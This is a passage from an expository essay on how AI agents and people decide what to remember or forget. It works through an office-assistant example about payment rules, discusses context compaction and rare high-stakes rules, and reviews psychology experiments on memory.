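The assistant has followed the rule and is back to its original credences, but its credence in "always" should be 0.92. The returned payment was equally unlikely under both remaining possibilities, so it left their ratio unchanged. Unless the assistant also kept a record of the payment, it has lost that evidence, because restoring a dropped proposition does not restore what the agent would have learned about it in the meantime.

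Even without new evidence, the rule doesn't determine how much credence to give the restored possibility. The choice of 0.2 in the example was lucky, because the third credence can't be inferred from the two that remain. An assistant that chose 0.05 would also satisfy the rule.

Keeping the old ratios isn't always right either. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that a new possibility can be relevant to the relative probabilities of the old ones. If a manager asks whether the account always needs two signatures, the question suggests that the account is unusual, which gives the assistant reason to shift some credence from "never" to "large payments only".

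### Knowing that something is missing

Under Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's second assumption, an agent can't know that it is unaware of a particular proposition, but it can still know that it is unaware of something. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø extend their theory to agents that expect to discover possibilities they can't yet describe. Such an agent can reserve some credence for the case where none of the possibilities it can describe is true.

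An agent that forgets deliberately can do better because it can leave a marker where the proposition was. For example, "I deleted a note about this account on May 3; the original is in the archive" refers to the lost rule without stating it. The assistant can then recognize that it no longer represents something about the account and decide whether to look. Suppose it gives a 10 percent chance that the deleted note was a rule that would save the company 8 units on this payment, as in the earlier example. Looking is worth 0.8 units on average, so the assistant should open the archive if that costs half a unit.

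The marker has to include the rough topic of the deleted note. If the assistant sees only a count of forty deleted notes, it learns that its memory is incomplete, which it probably knew, and has no more reason to stop at this payment than at any other. If the assistant also deleted the original, a marker can still prompt it to ask the manager, but the assistant can't recover the rule by itself.

Without a marker, an agent has to infer from surprises that it has left out a possibility. The returned payment had a 2 percent chance under each possibility the assistant still considered. If the assistant checks how well those possibilities predict what happens, and not only which of them predicts best, such a result gives it a reason to look for the missing one. But if the bank accepts a small payment with one signature, in breach of the company's own rule, the assistant has no surprise to investigate,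 because both remaining possibilities predicted that the bank would accept it.

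## Why forgetting rules can discard rare but serious risks

An assistant that deletes the rule about signatures without leaving a marker may never get a reason to restore it, so it has to decide correctly the first time. If the rule guards against a rare but serious loss, the assistant is likely to decide wrongly, even if it deletes only what seems to be worth least by the formula of need, gain and cost. The office figures below are invented, and the calculations with them don't come from any publication. Steps that come from published work appear with their authors or titles.

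### An empty record

Suppose the company's account now handles very large payments, and the assistant has one free slot for either the payment rule, the printer note or the door code. It needs the payment rule on only one day in 1,000, but on that day the rule prevents a loss of 2,000 units.

| | Share of days needed | Saving each time | Value per day | Value per day if the assistant underestimates its need for the payment rule tenfold |
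|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer note | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Door code | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payment rule | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The payment rule is worth four times as much as the door code, but the assistant doesn't know how often it will need each note. It has only a record of the last hundred days, and there is about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) that the payment rule wasn't used in that time. If it wasn't, an assistant that divides uses by days will value the rule at nothing. If it was used at least once, the estimate will be at least ten times too high. A hundred days is long enough to get a fair estimate for the printer note and the door code, but not for the payment rule.

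A longer record helps only slowly, because the assistant would need about 3,000 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one use of the rule. After a hundred days without one, it can conclude with similar confidence only that it needs the rule on fewer than 3 percent of days, so the rule could be worth anything from nothing to about 60 units a day. Its estimate of the rule's value therefore depends almost entirely on what it assumed before it started counting.

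Many agent memory systems delete entries by age or by how often the agent retrieves them. Hu and colleagues warn that deleting the least recently used entries may remove knowledge that an agent rarely needs but must have to decide correctly. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) notes that a system deciding what to forget can't rank notes by their similarity to a question it hasn't received yet. If it ranks them by recency instead, it will keep recent chatter and drop an old note about a user's allergy.

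### Rules that leave no trace

Using the rule can leave no record of its benefit. If the assistant reads the rule, gets a second signature and the payment goes through, the log shows only an ordinary payment that took a little longer than usual. The loss of 2,000 units would have appeared there only if the assistant had broken the rule. An agent that scores its notes by what happened after it used them will therefore count the delay but not the avoided loss. To measure that benefit directly, it would have to ignore the rule until the loss occurred.

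A requirement such as "put the invoice number on every payment" is different, because every payment shows that the assistant followed it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found a related difference in language models. The models received three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting, and then worked on a debugging task for up to 25 turns. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and 20 percent at turn 25, but it always included a required incident number.

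Gamage thinks the models attend less to an instruction as more text follows it. The experiment can't rule out another explanation, which is that each earlier response gives the model an example of following a requirement, while a missing bullet point leaves nothing to copy. The pattern is also less general than the paper's title suggests. The four models with detailed records almost always obeyed a ban on the word "however", and one of them usually left out a required closing phrase. The instructions stayed in the context window throughout, so the experiment tested whether the models complied with them, not whether they retained them.

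### Notes that matter only together

The greedy method of filling a notebook works well when notes overlap, but it can fail completely when they are useful only in combination. Suppose the assistant has a rule, "send nothing outside the company", and a fact, "Lee works elsewhere". Somebody asks it to send Lee the payroll file. The assistant needs both notes to prevent the leak, because with only the rule it would take Lee for a colleague, and with only the fact it would have no reason to refuse.

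Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information complements if each is worth more to an agent that has the other, and substitutes if each is worth less. In one of their examples, an agent wins 1 unit if it correctly predicts whether two random bits differ. Its chance of winning is still one half if it knows one bit, but it always wins if it knows both. Each bit is therefore worth nothing alone, and the pair is worth half a unit. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) finds the same pattern when the penalty is the prediction's squared error, with the pair worth 1/4.

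Whether the assistant keeps the rule and the fact about Lee depends on how it scores them. If it scores each by what it would add to an empty notebook, both get zero and it deletes both. If it scores each by what would be lost by removing it from the full notebook, both get the full value of preventing the leak. But the second method fails for duplicates. If the notebook contains the payment rule twice, removing either copy loses nothing, so an assistant that scores all its notes before deleting any will delete both copies. And if the assistant loses the fact about Lee by accident, it will correctly find that the rule no longer helps in this case, and may delete the rule too.

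Chen and Waggoner prove that this difficulty is general. With substitutes, efficient methods can guarantee 63 percent of the best value, as with overlapping notes. With complements, no efficient method that relies only on the values of the selections it tries can guarantee any fixed share of the best value. For example, suppose one set of 20 notes out of 40 prevents a disaster and no other set of 20 has any value. There are about 138 billion sets of 20, and failed tries give almost no information about which set to try next.

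### Summaries of summaries

A language-model agent on a long task may compact its history many times. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that each compaction starts from the output of the last one, so it can discard more information but not restore any. If the payment rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each compaction, and these chances are independent, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten, it would need about a 99 percent chance each time.

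The chances may not be independent, because some rules may be easier to lose than others. Suppose half of all rules always survive and each of the others has an 80 percent chance of surviving each summary. On average, 90 percent survive one summary, as before, but about 55 percent survive ten. A designer who tests only a single summary can't tell which of these figures to expect after ten.

A rule that the user stated only once is especially likely to be lost in a summary. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), when language models write summaries, they tend to overemphasize whatever the history repeats, whether or not it matters to the remaining work. In a session about invoices, suppliers' names may come up hundreds of times and a rule about payments only once. A summary can also weaken a rule without removing it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is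 a new text, which can change how settled a matter seems and how much caution it seems to call for. For example, "Never pay without a second signature" might become "the user is careful about payments".

### Deletions that nobody reviews

As in the example of the fifty invoices, a summary that omits the rule gives no sign of the omission. *KVMem* (2026) puts this in symbols. Let *C* be the compaction method and *H*₁ and *H*₂ be different histories, such as one with the payment rule and one without it. If *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), an agent that sees only the summary can't tell which history occurred.

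The agent can therefore correct only one of the two kinds of mistake it makes. Suppose the assistant reviews its notes every month and misjudges one in ten. It will probably delete a worthless note at the next review if it kept it by mistake, but it never gets another chance to judge a valuable note it has deleted. After twelve reviews it has lost 72 percent of its valuable notes. Nearly all the remaining notes are useful, so if the assistant judges its forgetting policy by looking through the notebook, the policy will seem to work very well.

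### Giving extreme outcomes more weight

The designer has to correct the estimate of how often a note will be needed, as well as weight notes by what is at stake. The calculation for the free slot already includes the stakes. It counts the full 2,000 units for the payment rule but still ranks the rule last when the need estimate is ten times too low. To correct the estimate, she could combine records from many offices. A thousand offices with a hundred days each would give her about a hundred uses, provided that somebody recorded when the rule had mattered. She could also set a minimum for the estimate. The payment rule is worth more than the door code as long as the assistant assumes that it will need the rule at least once in 4,000 days.

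Extreme outcomes may also deserve more attention than their probability alone would warrant. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, consider a person who judges an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If she imagines outcomes as often as they would really occur, she will usually miss a rare disaster. In Russian roulette with a six-round revolver, she would have to imagine 51 games to be 99.99 percent sure of considering death at least once. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, she would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering it.

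In their model, she instead imagines each outcome *o* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − *ū*|

where *p*(*o*) is its real probability, *u*(*o*) is its utility and *ū* is the average utility she has come to expect. When she averages the imagined outcomes, she gives the extreme ones less weight, to correct in part for having imagined them too often. The resulting estimate is biased, but it varies much less from one occasion to the next than an estimate from a few representative outcomes. With this method, a single imagined game of Russian roulette is almost certain to include death, and a single imagined outcome reveals the one-in-a-million disaster more than 99.8 percent of the time. She overestimates the danger of the roulette game about sixfold, but she makes the right decision.

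The payment rule gives a less dramatic result. Assuming an ordinary day brings a gain or loss of about 1 unit, an assistant that imagined representative days would need 693 of them for an even chance of thinking of the large loss, while one using the weighted method would have a two-thirds chance on its first attempt.

Lieder and colleagues also tested whether people think this way. They asked 78 people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and the more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency. They overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and underestimated by about half how many people had moved home. But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons, so Lieder and colleagues turned to experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, in which people chose between doors that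 gave or took away points. One door gave either 40 points or none, and another took away either 40 or none, always with equal chances. People tended to recall the extreme outcome first and to judge it more frequent. Participants in the two experiments of *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* also tended to recall it first.

This is good evidence that people's memories favor extreme outcomes, but weaker evidence that they do so because it makes the best use of limited time. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how long it takes a person to imagine an outcome, so they can conclude only that the bias could be rational.

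The payment rule concerns a loss that is both extreme and rare, and people's memories seem to help too little with such losses. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) had people choose repeatedly between losing 4 points for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 40. Both options lost 4 points on average, so neither was a mistake, but people gambled 79 percent of the time, as if the large loss hardly counted. Another group chose between a certain gain of 36 points and a gamble that paid 40 points nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. In that group, getting nothing was rare but not extreme, and people gambled 91 percent of the time. People neglected the rare outcome less when it was extreme, but its rarity had the larger effect.

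An agent designed to copy human memory would therefore still forget some rare, serious risks. The model also depends on the agent's experience. In the version that includes learning, people remember an outcome more strongly the further it was from what they expected. An assistant that always obeys the payment rule never experiences the loss, so somebody has to tell it how large the loss would be.

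### Remedies that don't depend on the ranking

An archive makes a wrong ranking less harmful. According to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), memory systems that keep raw copies can recover a dropped detail when a later question requires it, whereas errors from repeated irreversible summaries compound. The assistant could keep a short index in its working memory instead of a marker for each deleted note. One line in the index, such as "rules about company accounts: see archive", can cover any number of rules. If the assistant makes ten payments a day and the payment rule is worth 2 units a day, checking the archive before every payment is worthwhile if each check uses less than 0.2 units.

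Reminders tied to types of action work even if the agent suspects nothing. The payment software could show all the payment rules whenever the assistant opens a payment form, so the assistant would not have to remember them or estimate how often it needs them. This works best for actions that a program can easily recognize. A reminder to send nothing outside the company could appear whenever the assistant writes an email, but it would prevent the leak only if the program also looked up where Lee works. It wouldn't appear if the assistant put the payroll file in a shared folder instead.

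The assistant could also replace many specific rules with a general one, such as "ask before making an unusual payment". This saves space and makes it easier to measure how often the rule is needed. If twenty rules each matter on one day in 1,000, a general rule that covers all of them matters on about one day in 50, and there is an 86 percent chance that a hundred days of records include at least one such day. But without the specific rules, the assistant may not recognize that a payment is unusual. A general rule also tends to lose its exceptions, which *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists among the details that compression discards first. And if the rule leads to five needless questions a day, the manager may start to approve payments without reading the requests.

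A protected store prevents the losses that come from repeated summaries, because the rules inside it always survive them. Researchers have tested versions of this idea, such as the pinned constraints in *Governance Decay* (2026), and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measures how often instructions disappear without such protection. In principle, the weak point is that the assistant has to recognize a rule as worth protecting when it first encounters it, perhaps in a passing remark.

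Reminders seem the most reliable of these remedies where they apply, because they work even if the agent never judged the rule correctly. The archive covers more cases, but the assistant has to search it, so it works best when a reminder prompts the search.

### Far-fetched disasters and outdated rules

The main objection to giving priority to high stakes is that notes about far-fetched disasters will fill the memory. Suppose the assistant has a note that the building will explode if the printer's red light blinks twice, with a loss of 10^9 units. If the daily chance of this is one in a hundred million, the note is worth 10 units a day, five times as much as the payment rule, but if the chance is one in a trillion, the note is worth only 0.001 units a day. The assistant could not work out which figure is closer from any records it could keep, and anybody could move a note up the ranking by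 describing a worse disaster.

Lieder and colleagues' model provides a partial answer. It multiplies extremity by probability, so highly improbable outcomes generally remain unlikely to come to mind. If the explosion had a one-in-a-trillion chance, it would account for only about one in a thousand of the outcomes the assistant imagined. But the assistant can't do this calculation without knowing the probability. Another drawback is that, in a simulation of people valuing insurance, the simulated people overestimated the expected loss at least twofold in 64 percent of cases.

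Another reply is to cap the loss that any one note can count as preventing. With a cap of 10,000 units, the note about the explosion is worth at most 0.0001 units a day, even at the higher probability, and the payment rule keeps its full value. A cap makes sense for money, since a company can't lose more than it has, but it would undervalue a rule that protects people's lives.

A better reply is to reserve a small, fixed space for serious risks and admit only rules that a responsible person has issued. Far-fetched disasters then can't displace the door code, because the space can't grow, or the payment rule, because only issued rules are admitted. An office might have thirty such rules, which at twenty words each would take up less than one percent of a current language model's context window. The assistant only has to check who gave the instruction, which it can usually do, instead of estimating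 a tiny probability. But this doesn't protect against a danger that nobody has written a rule about.

The other half of the objection is that protected rules become outdated. *Forget to Improve* (2026) argues that a memory that keeps everything takes up more space and loses accuracy to stale or corrupted entries. Deleting stale entries is risky too, because the agent has to identify them correctly. Vinayaka's *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) tested three language models with a memory that deleted facts labeled as outdated. Deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points when the labels were always right, but lowered it by about 18 points with the least reliable labels tested. Wrongly deleting a fact did more harm than wrongly keeping one, so Vinayaka recommends keeping facts, without labels, unless somebody has checked how often deletion removes a needed one.

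The difference is much larger for the payment rule. If the rule is outdated and the assistant keeps it, a payment costs an extra 2 units for a signature that nobody requires. If the rule is still in force and the assistant has deleted it, the company loses 2,000 units. The assistant should therefore delete the rule only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the rule is outdated. Asking the manager would be simpler.

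Permissions, by contrast, are riskier to keep than to delete. Suppose Lee has left the company, but the protected store still contains the note "Lee may receive the payroll file". Keeping the note could cause a leak, while deleting it would at worst lead the assistant to ask an unnecessary question. A designer could let permissions expire unless somebody renews them, and keep prohibitions until the person who issued them withdraws them.

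## Experiments on what people remember and represent

Psychologists have long observed that people more easily remember information they have used recently or often. A designer who ranks an agent's notes by how recently and how often the agent used them is copying this pattern. Whether it is worth copying depends on how well it fits the demands people face. It also matters whether people can drop information on purpose, and which details they keep when they know what a decision depends on.

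### Forgetting that follows past use

Anderson and Milson based their retrieval rule on the assumption that an item's past use is a good guide to whether a person will need it next. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, tested this assumption on three records of everyday demands on memory: the words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, the words that people said to young children, and the senders of the email that Anderson received over almost five years. They used an item's appearances over 100 days, or 100 utterances, to predict whether it would appear on the next day or in the next utterance.

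The number of past appearances predicted future appearances very well. In the headlines, a word's chance of appearing on day 101 was almost equal to the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. For example, "Reagan" appeared on 52 days in one 100-day stretch, and words with that record had roughly a 52 percent chance of appearing the next day. In speech to children the chance was 0.76 times the past share, and in email 0.9 times, because new words and new senders kept appearing.

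The chance that a word would appear in the headlines also fell with the time since its last appearance, quickly at first and then more slowly. By the formula that Anderson and Schooler fitted to the headlines, a word that last appeared yesterday has about a 12 percent chance of appearing today. The chance is 2.6 percent after ten days and 0.5 percent after 90 days. This is a power function, in which the odds are proportional to the elapsed time raised to a fixed power, here −0.73. If the decline were exponential, the odds would fall by the same fraction every day, and the first two figures would imply a chance of about one in a hundred million after 90 days. If an office assistant's notes follow the same pattern as headlines, a designer who uses exponential decay for them will treat the old ones as useless much too early.

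Human forgetting follows a similar curve. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them between 20 minutes and 31 days later. His savings also followed a power function of the delay, but a much flatter one, with an exponent of −0.126. Each doubling of the delay cut his savings by about 8 percent, whereas it cut a headline word's odds of reappearing by about 40 percent. The theory allows for this difference because it predicts that a measure such as recall or speed will be some power of the odds that a person needs the item, but doesn't specify which power. It therefore predicts the shape of the curve but leaves its steepness open.

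The match extends to the spacing between uses. In a 1976 experiment by Glenberg, people studied an item twice. They did better on a test soon afterward if the two study sessions had been close together, and better on a much later test if the sessions had been further apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same pattern among words and senders that had appeared exactly twice in the window. Two mentions in one week suggest a passing story, while two mentions a month apart suggest a subject that keeps coming back. An agent that records only a count and a last-used date for each note loses this information.

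### Words marked to be forgotten

People can also drop information when told they won't need it. Woodward and Bjork (1971), in *Forgetting and Remembering in Free Recall*, showed 36 students six lists of 24 common nouns. After each word, a colored dot indicated whether to remember or forget it. Students earned a cent for each "remember" word they wrote down after a list and lost a cent for each "forget" word. They recalled half of the "remember" words and wrote down fewer than 2 percent of the "forget" words.

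After the last list, the experimenters pretended that the study was over, then offered the students a cent for every word they could recall, whether it had been marked "remember" or "forget". Students recalled 23.3 percent of the "remember" words and 4.7 percent of the "forget" words, or about three of the 72 they had seen. Showing a word for four seconds instead of one made little difference. The students reported that they held each word in mind until the dot appeared, and rehearsed it only if the dot meant "remember".

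The missing words were still in memory, however. In a second experiment, 48 students saw lists made up of categories, such as four kinds of tree, with some words in most categories marked "remember" and others "forget". On a surprise test, they recalled 44.7 percent of the "remember" words and 12.7 percent of the "forget" words. Recalling "remember" words evidently helped students recall "forget" words from the same category. Where a category had two of each, students who recalled both "remember" words went on to recall at least one "forget" word 53 percent of the time, while those who recalled neither almost never recalled a "forget" word.

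Tests of recognition support the same conclusion. According to Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983), people usually recognize a "forget" word when they see it again, sometimes as reliably as a "remember" word, so researchers have rejected the idea that the instruction to forget erases the word. Bjork and Woodward (1973) traced the difference in recall to how people rehearse and organize the words while studying them, and found less support for the idea that people hold words back when recalling the list.

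So a person who drops something on purpose can still recover it if a related item or a direct question leads back to it, but she can't find it by searching for whatever she has dropped. This is safer than deletion, and many programs could easily do the same by moving notes out of use without erasing them. The benefit depends on what else the agent remembers. If the assistant has also stopped using every other note about the account, nothing will lead it back to the rule about signatures.

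The students forgot the marks as well as the words. When they recalled a "forget" word in the first experiment, they identified it as such only 45 percent of the time. An office worker would make the equivalent mistake by remembering that Lee may receive the payroll file but not that the manager has withdrawn the permission.

The main limit of these experiments is that the experimenters chose the labels. The students showed that they could follow a label, for a cent a word, when the labels were always right until the surprise test. The results don't show how well people choose labels for themselves.

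### Memory upkeep as a series of decisions

*Deciding to Remember* (Suchow and Griffiths, 2016) models the choice of what to keep in mind for a short time as a Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions, made up of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards.

In their model, the agent divides a limited number of units of something like attention among its memories. The state is the current division, such as 5, 4 and 1 for three memories that share ten units. The agent's action at each step is to choose a memory to refresh. That memory gains a unit, while a unit picked at random fades. A memory with one unit left therefore has a 10 percent chance of disappearing at each step in which the agent refreshes a different one, and once it disappears the agent can't refresh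 it. The reward depends on what the task requires the agent to remember.

Suchow and Griffiths calculated the best policy for ten units, three memories and several kinds of reward. The percentages here describe that calculated policy, not people's behavior. When one stable memory was enough, the policy refreshed a memory of above-median strength 64 percent of the time. When the agent needed several memories, that figure fell to 29 percent, because the policy mostly refreshed the weaker ones. When one memory was worth more than the others, the policy refreshed that one for as long as any of it was left.

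The difference makes sense because an agent that needs only one memory does best to protect the strongest and let the others go, while an agent that needs three must keep strengthening whichever is closest to being lost. If designers develop a memory policy on questions that each depend on a single fact, it may work badly for the assistant that has to combine "send nothing outside the company" with "Lee works elsewhere".

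Suchow and Griffiths compared their model with people using results from earlier experiments. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, people held the colors of two squares in mind, and a second later a cue sometimes indicated which square would be tested. They remembered the cued color better and forgot the other almost entirely. A simple rule reproduces this behavior by refreshing each memory with a probability proportional to its strength raised to some power. If the power is positive, strong memories are refreshed more often, and if it is negative, weak ones are. An agent that refreshes memories at random doesn't behave like the people in the experiment.

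Any such rule requires the agent to know how strong its memories are. Suppose an agent has three memories, with its units divided 5, 4 and 1 among them, and uses the power −1, which favors weak memories. If it knows these strengths exactly, it refreshes the weakest memory 69 percent of the time. Suppose instead that at each step it can look at only one randomly chosen unit and see which memory that unit belongs to. If it estimates strengths as Suchow and Griffiths propose, by adding one to the number of units it has seen from each memory, it refreshes the weakest memory 38 percent of the time, only slightly more often than if it picked a memory at random.

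In a larger simulation, with 12 memories sharing 128 units, the agent remembered more when it could inspect more units at each step. An agent that knows little about the state of its memory does worse with every policy that depends on that state, because it can't carry out the policy. A random inspection is also least likely to reveal the memory that most needs attention, so an agent can let a rule fade even if it values that rule highly.

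### Searching memory and giving up

People also use knowledge of their own memory to decide how long to search it. *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) describes recall as uneven progress toward a threshold, which is faster on average for stronger memories. Someone trying to recall a name doesn't know how strong the memory is, so she estimates it from how much progress she has made and how long she has spent. On this account, this changing estimate is the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory somewhere. As in Anderson and Milson's rule, she should keep searching only while the expected gain is worth the effort.

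The calculation is difficult because her chance of success depends on how long she will go on searching, which depends on decisions she hasn't yet made. Callaway and colleagues therefore treat the search as a Markov decision process too, with her beliefs about the memory as the state and "continue" or "stop" as the actions.

Under the resulting policy, people should recall stronger memories faster when they succeed, but take longer to give up on them when they fail. Costermans and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 1992, using general knowledge questions. But their participants rated their feeling of knowing after searching, so a long search might have produced the strong feeling. Callaway and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the strength of each memory before the search began. In two preregistered experiments, people gave up sooner on weaker memories, and when they could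 try to recall either of two answers, they spent more of their time on the one they remembered better. The model matched the direction of these effects well and their size moderately well.

Searching for the stronger memory is sensible when both answers are worth the same. In an office, though, the stronger memory is likely to be the printer note. The stopping rule allows for this by including the value of success, so a person who knows that a great deal depends on a half-remembered rule should keep trying to recall it, though she can only start if she suspects that the rule exists.

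Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022), in *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, studied what triggers a memory search. They trained a neural network to predict the next event in a series, rewarding correct predictions, penalizing wrong ones, and giving nothing for "don't know". The network could look up stored records of earlier events. It learned to do so selectively, depending partly on how uncertain it was about the next event, because looking up an irrelevant record could lead to a confident mistake.

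Brain scans suggest that people are selective in a similar way. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues set out to explain, people watched the second half of a television episode either right after the first half or a day later. During the first two minutes of the second half, those who had waited a day showed more coordinated activity between the cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memories of events. The others still had the story in mind, so they had less reason to search their memories.

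An agent that searches only when it is uncertain will save time and avoid many errors, but it is poorly protected against forgetting a rule. After fifty payments with one signature, the assistant is confident about how to make the fifty-first, so it doesn't search.

### Which details people keep

A person has to represent a detail before it can fade or become hard to find. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) report six experiments, with 2,364 participants, on how much detail people want in a description of causes and effects. In the first, 450 adults each read about an imaginary mushroom, insect or rock, then rated how good it would be to include various statements in a summary. The larvae of the insect, the Bricofly, often develop blue wings in a warm tank and hardly ever in a cold one. A short statement about it mentioned only the warm tank, while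 a more detailed one mentioned a warm, humid tank.

In warm, dry tanks, 70 percent of the insects developed blue wings, and the examples about mushrooms and rocks used matching percentages. When the figure for warm, humid tanks was also 70 percent, people rated the short statement higher. When it was 85 percent, they rated the two statements about equally, and when it was 98 percent, they preferred the detailed one. People seem to like brevity for its own sake, but they will give it up for detail that makes a large enough difference.

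The fourth experiment separated the amount of information from its usefulness. People imagined stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines. Type-1 Reptol worked for 85 or 98 percent of patients, and type-2 Reptol for 70 percent. Some participants had to stock every medicine that worked for at least half of patients, so they should stock both types. They rated "Reptol" and "type-1 Reptol" about equally as descriptions of what reduces headaches. For others the threshold was 80 percent, so they had to leave out type 2, and they clearly preferred "type-1 Reptol". This is an example of the value of information, since the detail mattered more to people when it could change a decision.

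Kinney and Lombrozo analyzed the answers of 372 people in this experiment and excluded 408 who failed comprehension checks, so the main result comes from unusually careful readers. The researchers found a similar pattern when they included everyone. In the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote their own summaries without the data in front of them, and they distinguished the types more often when their decision had depended on the difference.

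The last experiment most resembles the assistant's choice of what to write in its notebook. In a role-playing game, 202 people saw a table showing how well three mushrooms and two flowers restored health. They would lose the table but could buy one of two note cards. One card recorded only that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. The short card cost 100 gold coins, and the detailed card cost either 100 or 120.

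When the prices were equal, most people bought the detailed card. Kinney and Lombrozo's regression implies that charging 20 coins more for it cut the odds of buying it by about 90 percent. The odds were about three times as high when the mushrooms differed widely in strength (99, 81 and 63) as when they were nearly the same (82, 81 and 80). People therefore responded both to the card's price and to what they would lose without the detail. But in another version of the experiment, only the price had a clear effect.

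A note that is enough for one decision can be useless for a later one. If the pharmacist records only that Reptol works, and the manager later raises the standard from 50 to 80 percent, the pharmacist can't tell from the note which type to take off the shelf. The participants knew their decision before they judged what to keep, but an agent that permanently deletes details has to guess which decisions it will face.

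Learning what matters can make people worse at remembering what they have just seen. Shin and Gerstenberg (2023), in *Learning what matters*, showed people a machine that switched on for some objects and not others. For some participants, for example, only shape mattered, so cubes of any color would work. After 16 rounds of predicting whether the machine was on, they had to pick out the object they had just seen. When they got it wrong, they tended to choose an object with the right shape and the wrong color. People tested after only two rounds, before they had time to learn the rule, picked the right object more often.

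The difference between the two kinds of error was clear when the last round gave no feedback, but fell just short of statistical significance when people saw whether their last prediction was correct. In a further experiment, people predicted whether a block sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line, and their errors also favored the features relevant to the prediction.

Planning has a similar effect. Shin and Gerstenberg describe work by Ho and colleagues (2022) in which people planned routes through a maze and later had to recall where the obstacles were. They remembered obstacles better if those obstacles had affected their route. This is a good use of limited memory for a single trip, but if somebody blocks the chosen route, the traveler needs to know where the obstacles she ignored are. An assistant that becomes skilled at ordinary payments may similarly stop noticing which account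 each payment comes from, even though the rule about signatures depends on the account.

### Were the models fitted afterwards?

These experiments may not show that people manage their memories about as well as anyone could with the same resources, because a theorist who can choose the goal, the penalties for using memory and the parameters can make almost any behavior look optimal.

Anderson and Schooler have a partial answer, because they measured the demands on memory separately from memory itself. Finding the same curves in newspapers, speech and email makes a coincidence less likely, and the match in the effect of spacing is hard to dismiss. But they tested only whether the curves had similar shapes, and power functions are common. In their equation for how memories fade, they chose one constant because it worked in all their examples, and set a second to 0.125 for one experiment and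 1.5 for another. They believe that the environment shaped memory, but concede that the resemblance could be accidental.

Comparing Suchow and Griffiths's model with people provides weaker evidence. The experiments already existed, and the exponent in the refreshing rule could be adjusted to match their results. Beating an agent that refreshes memories at random is also a weak test. The model is more useful for working out what a given goal requires than for showing that people do it.

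A better test is to change what people need and see whether they keep different information. Kinney and Lombrozo did this by changing the pharmacy's standard and the price of the note card, and Shin and Gerstenberg did it by varying which features controlled the machine. Both teams, like Callaway and colleagues, recorded their predictions beforehand. The results are fairly good evidence that people adjust what they keep to a goal they know about, but the effect did not appear in one version of the note card experiment, which suggests that the adjustment is not very dependable. Even if the predictions fit people's behavior perfectly, that would not show that people's memory habits are right for an agent with other goals, such as an assistant looking after somebody else's money.

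### Small stakes and rare dangers

None of these experiments gave people much to lose. Woodward and Bjork's students received a dollar plus a cent for each word, and Kinney and Lombrozo's players spent imaginary coins. The experiments also included nothing that was needed as rarely as the payment rule. Each student in Woodward and Bjork's first experiment saw 144 words. If one word in a thousand had carried a heavy penalty if forgotten, only about five of the 36 students would have seen such a word, far too few to show whether people treat it differently.

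Records of everyday use also cover rare, serious events poorly. Anderson and Schooler's curves for the effect of delay include only items that had appeared at least once in the previous 100 days, so an item needed on one day in 1,000 would usually be missing. Their data also count an email from a friend and an email warning of a fire as one use each. People in gambling experiments mostly neglected rare outcomes, including relatively extreme losses, but losing 40 points is much less serious than a danger to their lives or savings. People might take more care with such a danger, or they might make the same mistake. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to it to find out.

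The memory tests also differed from real work because the experimenter decided when people should try to remember and told them what to look for. Larger payments would not remove this difference. Woodward and Bjork's students recalled some of the "forget" words because the experimenter asked for them and offered a cent for each. The assistant gets no such prompt to check whether it has forgotten a rule when it opens an ordinary invoice.

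## Tests of memory policies in language-model agents

Long before language models, programs that learn could be slowed down by what they stored. PRODIGY/EBL, a problem solver from the 1980s, searched for steps that would lead to a goal and learned control rules about which steps to try and which to skip, which were meant to speed up its searches. It could become slower as it learned more, because it had to check every rule at each step, and with enough rules the checking took longer than the searching it avoided. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, concluded that learned knowledge is useful only if applying it saves more time in total than is spent testing whether it applies.

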